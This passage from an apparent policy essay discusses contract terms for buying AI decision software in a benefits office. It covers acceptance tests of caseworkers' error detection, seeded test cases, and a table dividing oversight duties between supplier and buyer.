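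Suppliers can also fairly object that they control neither the buyer's staff nor its workload. Comparing two groups in the same office partly addresses this, because both have the same managers and queue. But if caseworkers have two minutes per file, nobody will read even an excellent explanation, and the comparison will show no benefit. The buyer might have little reason to prevent this if a failed test earns it a discount. The contract should therefore state the training and time per file that the test requires, and a failed test should not count against the supplier if the office did not provide them. Some suppliers will still raise their price to cover the risk, so the office could offer a bonus for passing instead of a penalty for failing.

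*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises oversight research for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks, and says that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real settings. An acceptance test is less artificial than most experiments, since it uses real operators and real files, but caseworkers will probably take more care than usual because they know they are being tested. If both groups take equally more care, the difference between them may still be informative, but the error detection rate will be higher than in ordinary work.

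Seeding errors in the live queue gives a more realistic rate. The office has to keep seeded decisions from reaching real applicants, which it can do by using closed cases and having the software stop each decision before it takes effect. It should also tell staff that seeded cases will appear occasionally, but not when. If managers used the results to discipline individuals, caseworkers would have a reason to reject anything doubtful, and the results would start to reflect their fear of discipline.

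The last objection is that explanations also serve applicants and auditors. Explanations that fail the operator test can still serve these groups, so the remedy in the sample clause lets the office remove them from the caseworker's screen but still requires the supplier to produce them. An optional duty in the European Commission's 2025 clauses suits this purpose. The supplier must give the buyer the information needed to explain how the system produced an output and to let affected people verify it, and the buyer may share that information with the affected people.

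### Dividing the duties

Gaube and colleagues divide the conditions for effective oversight into technical, human and organisational factors. A supplier controls most of the technical factors, such as the interface and its warnings. The deployer controls the organisational ones, such as time and authority, and most of the human ones, though it may need the supplier's help with training. A contract could divide the parties' obligations in the same way.

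| Matter | Supplier's duty | Buyer's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations for operators | Provide them, and revise them if they fail the test | Run the test and share the results |
| Test cases | Run the system on them without special adjustments | Choose them, establish the right answers and keep them secret |
| Training and workload | State the known weaknesses and the time a proper check takes | Provide the training and the time |
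| Affected people and auditors | Supply reasons, logs and access to the model version used | Answer the applicant and check the facts |
| Model changes | Give notice and access to both versions | Rerun the cases before switching |

The table makes the supplier responsible for a result only on the operator's screen. Its other duties are only to deliver something, because a delivery is what those recipients need. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found by writing down the roles that each overseer might leave the work to the other. A supplier and a buyer could easily do the same with a problem such as misread payslips, so the contract should name one person on each side who must act when caseworkers report a pattern of errors. It should also name an independent reviewer to decide which outputs in the test were wrong, because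 the two sides have a reason to disagree once a payment depends on the result.
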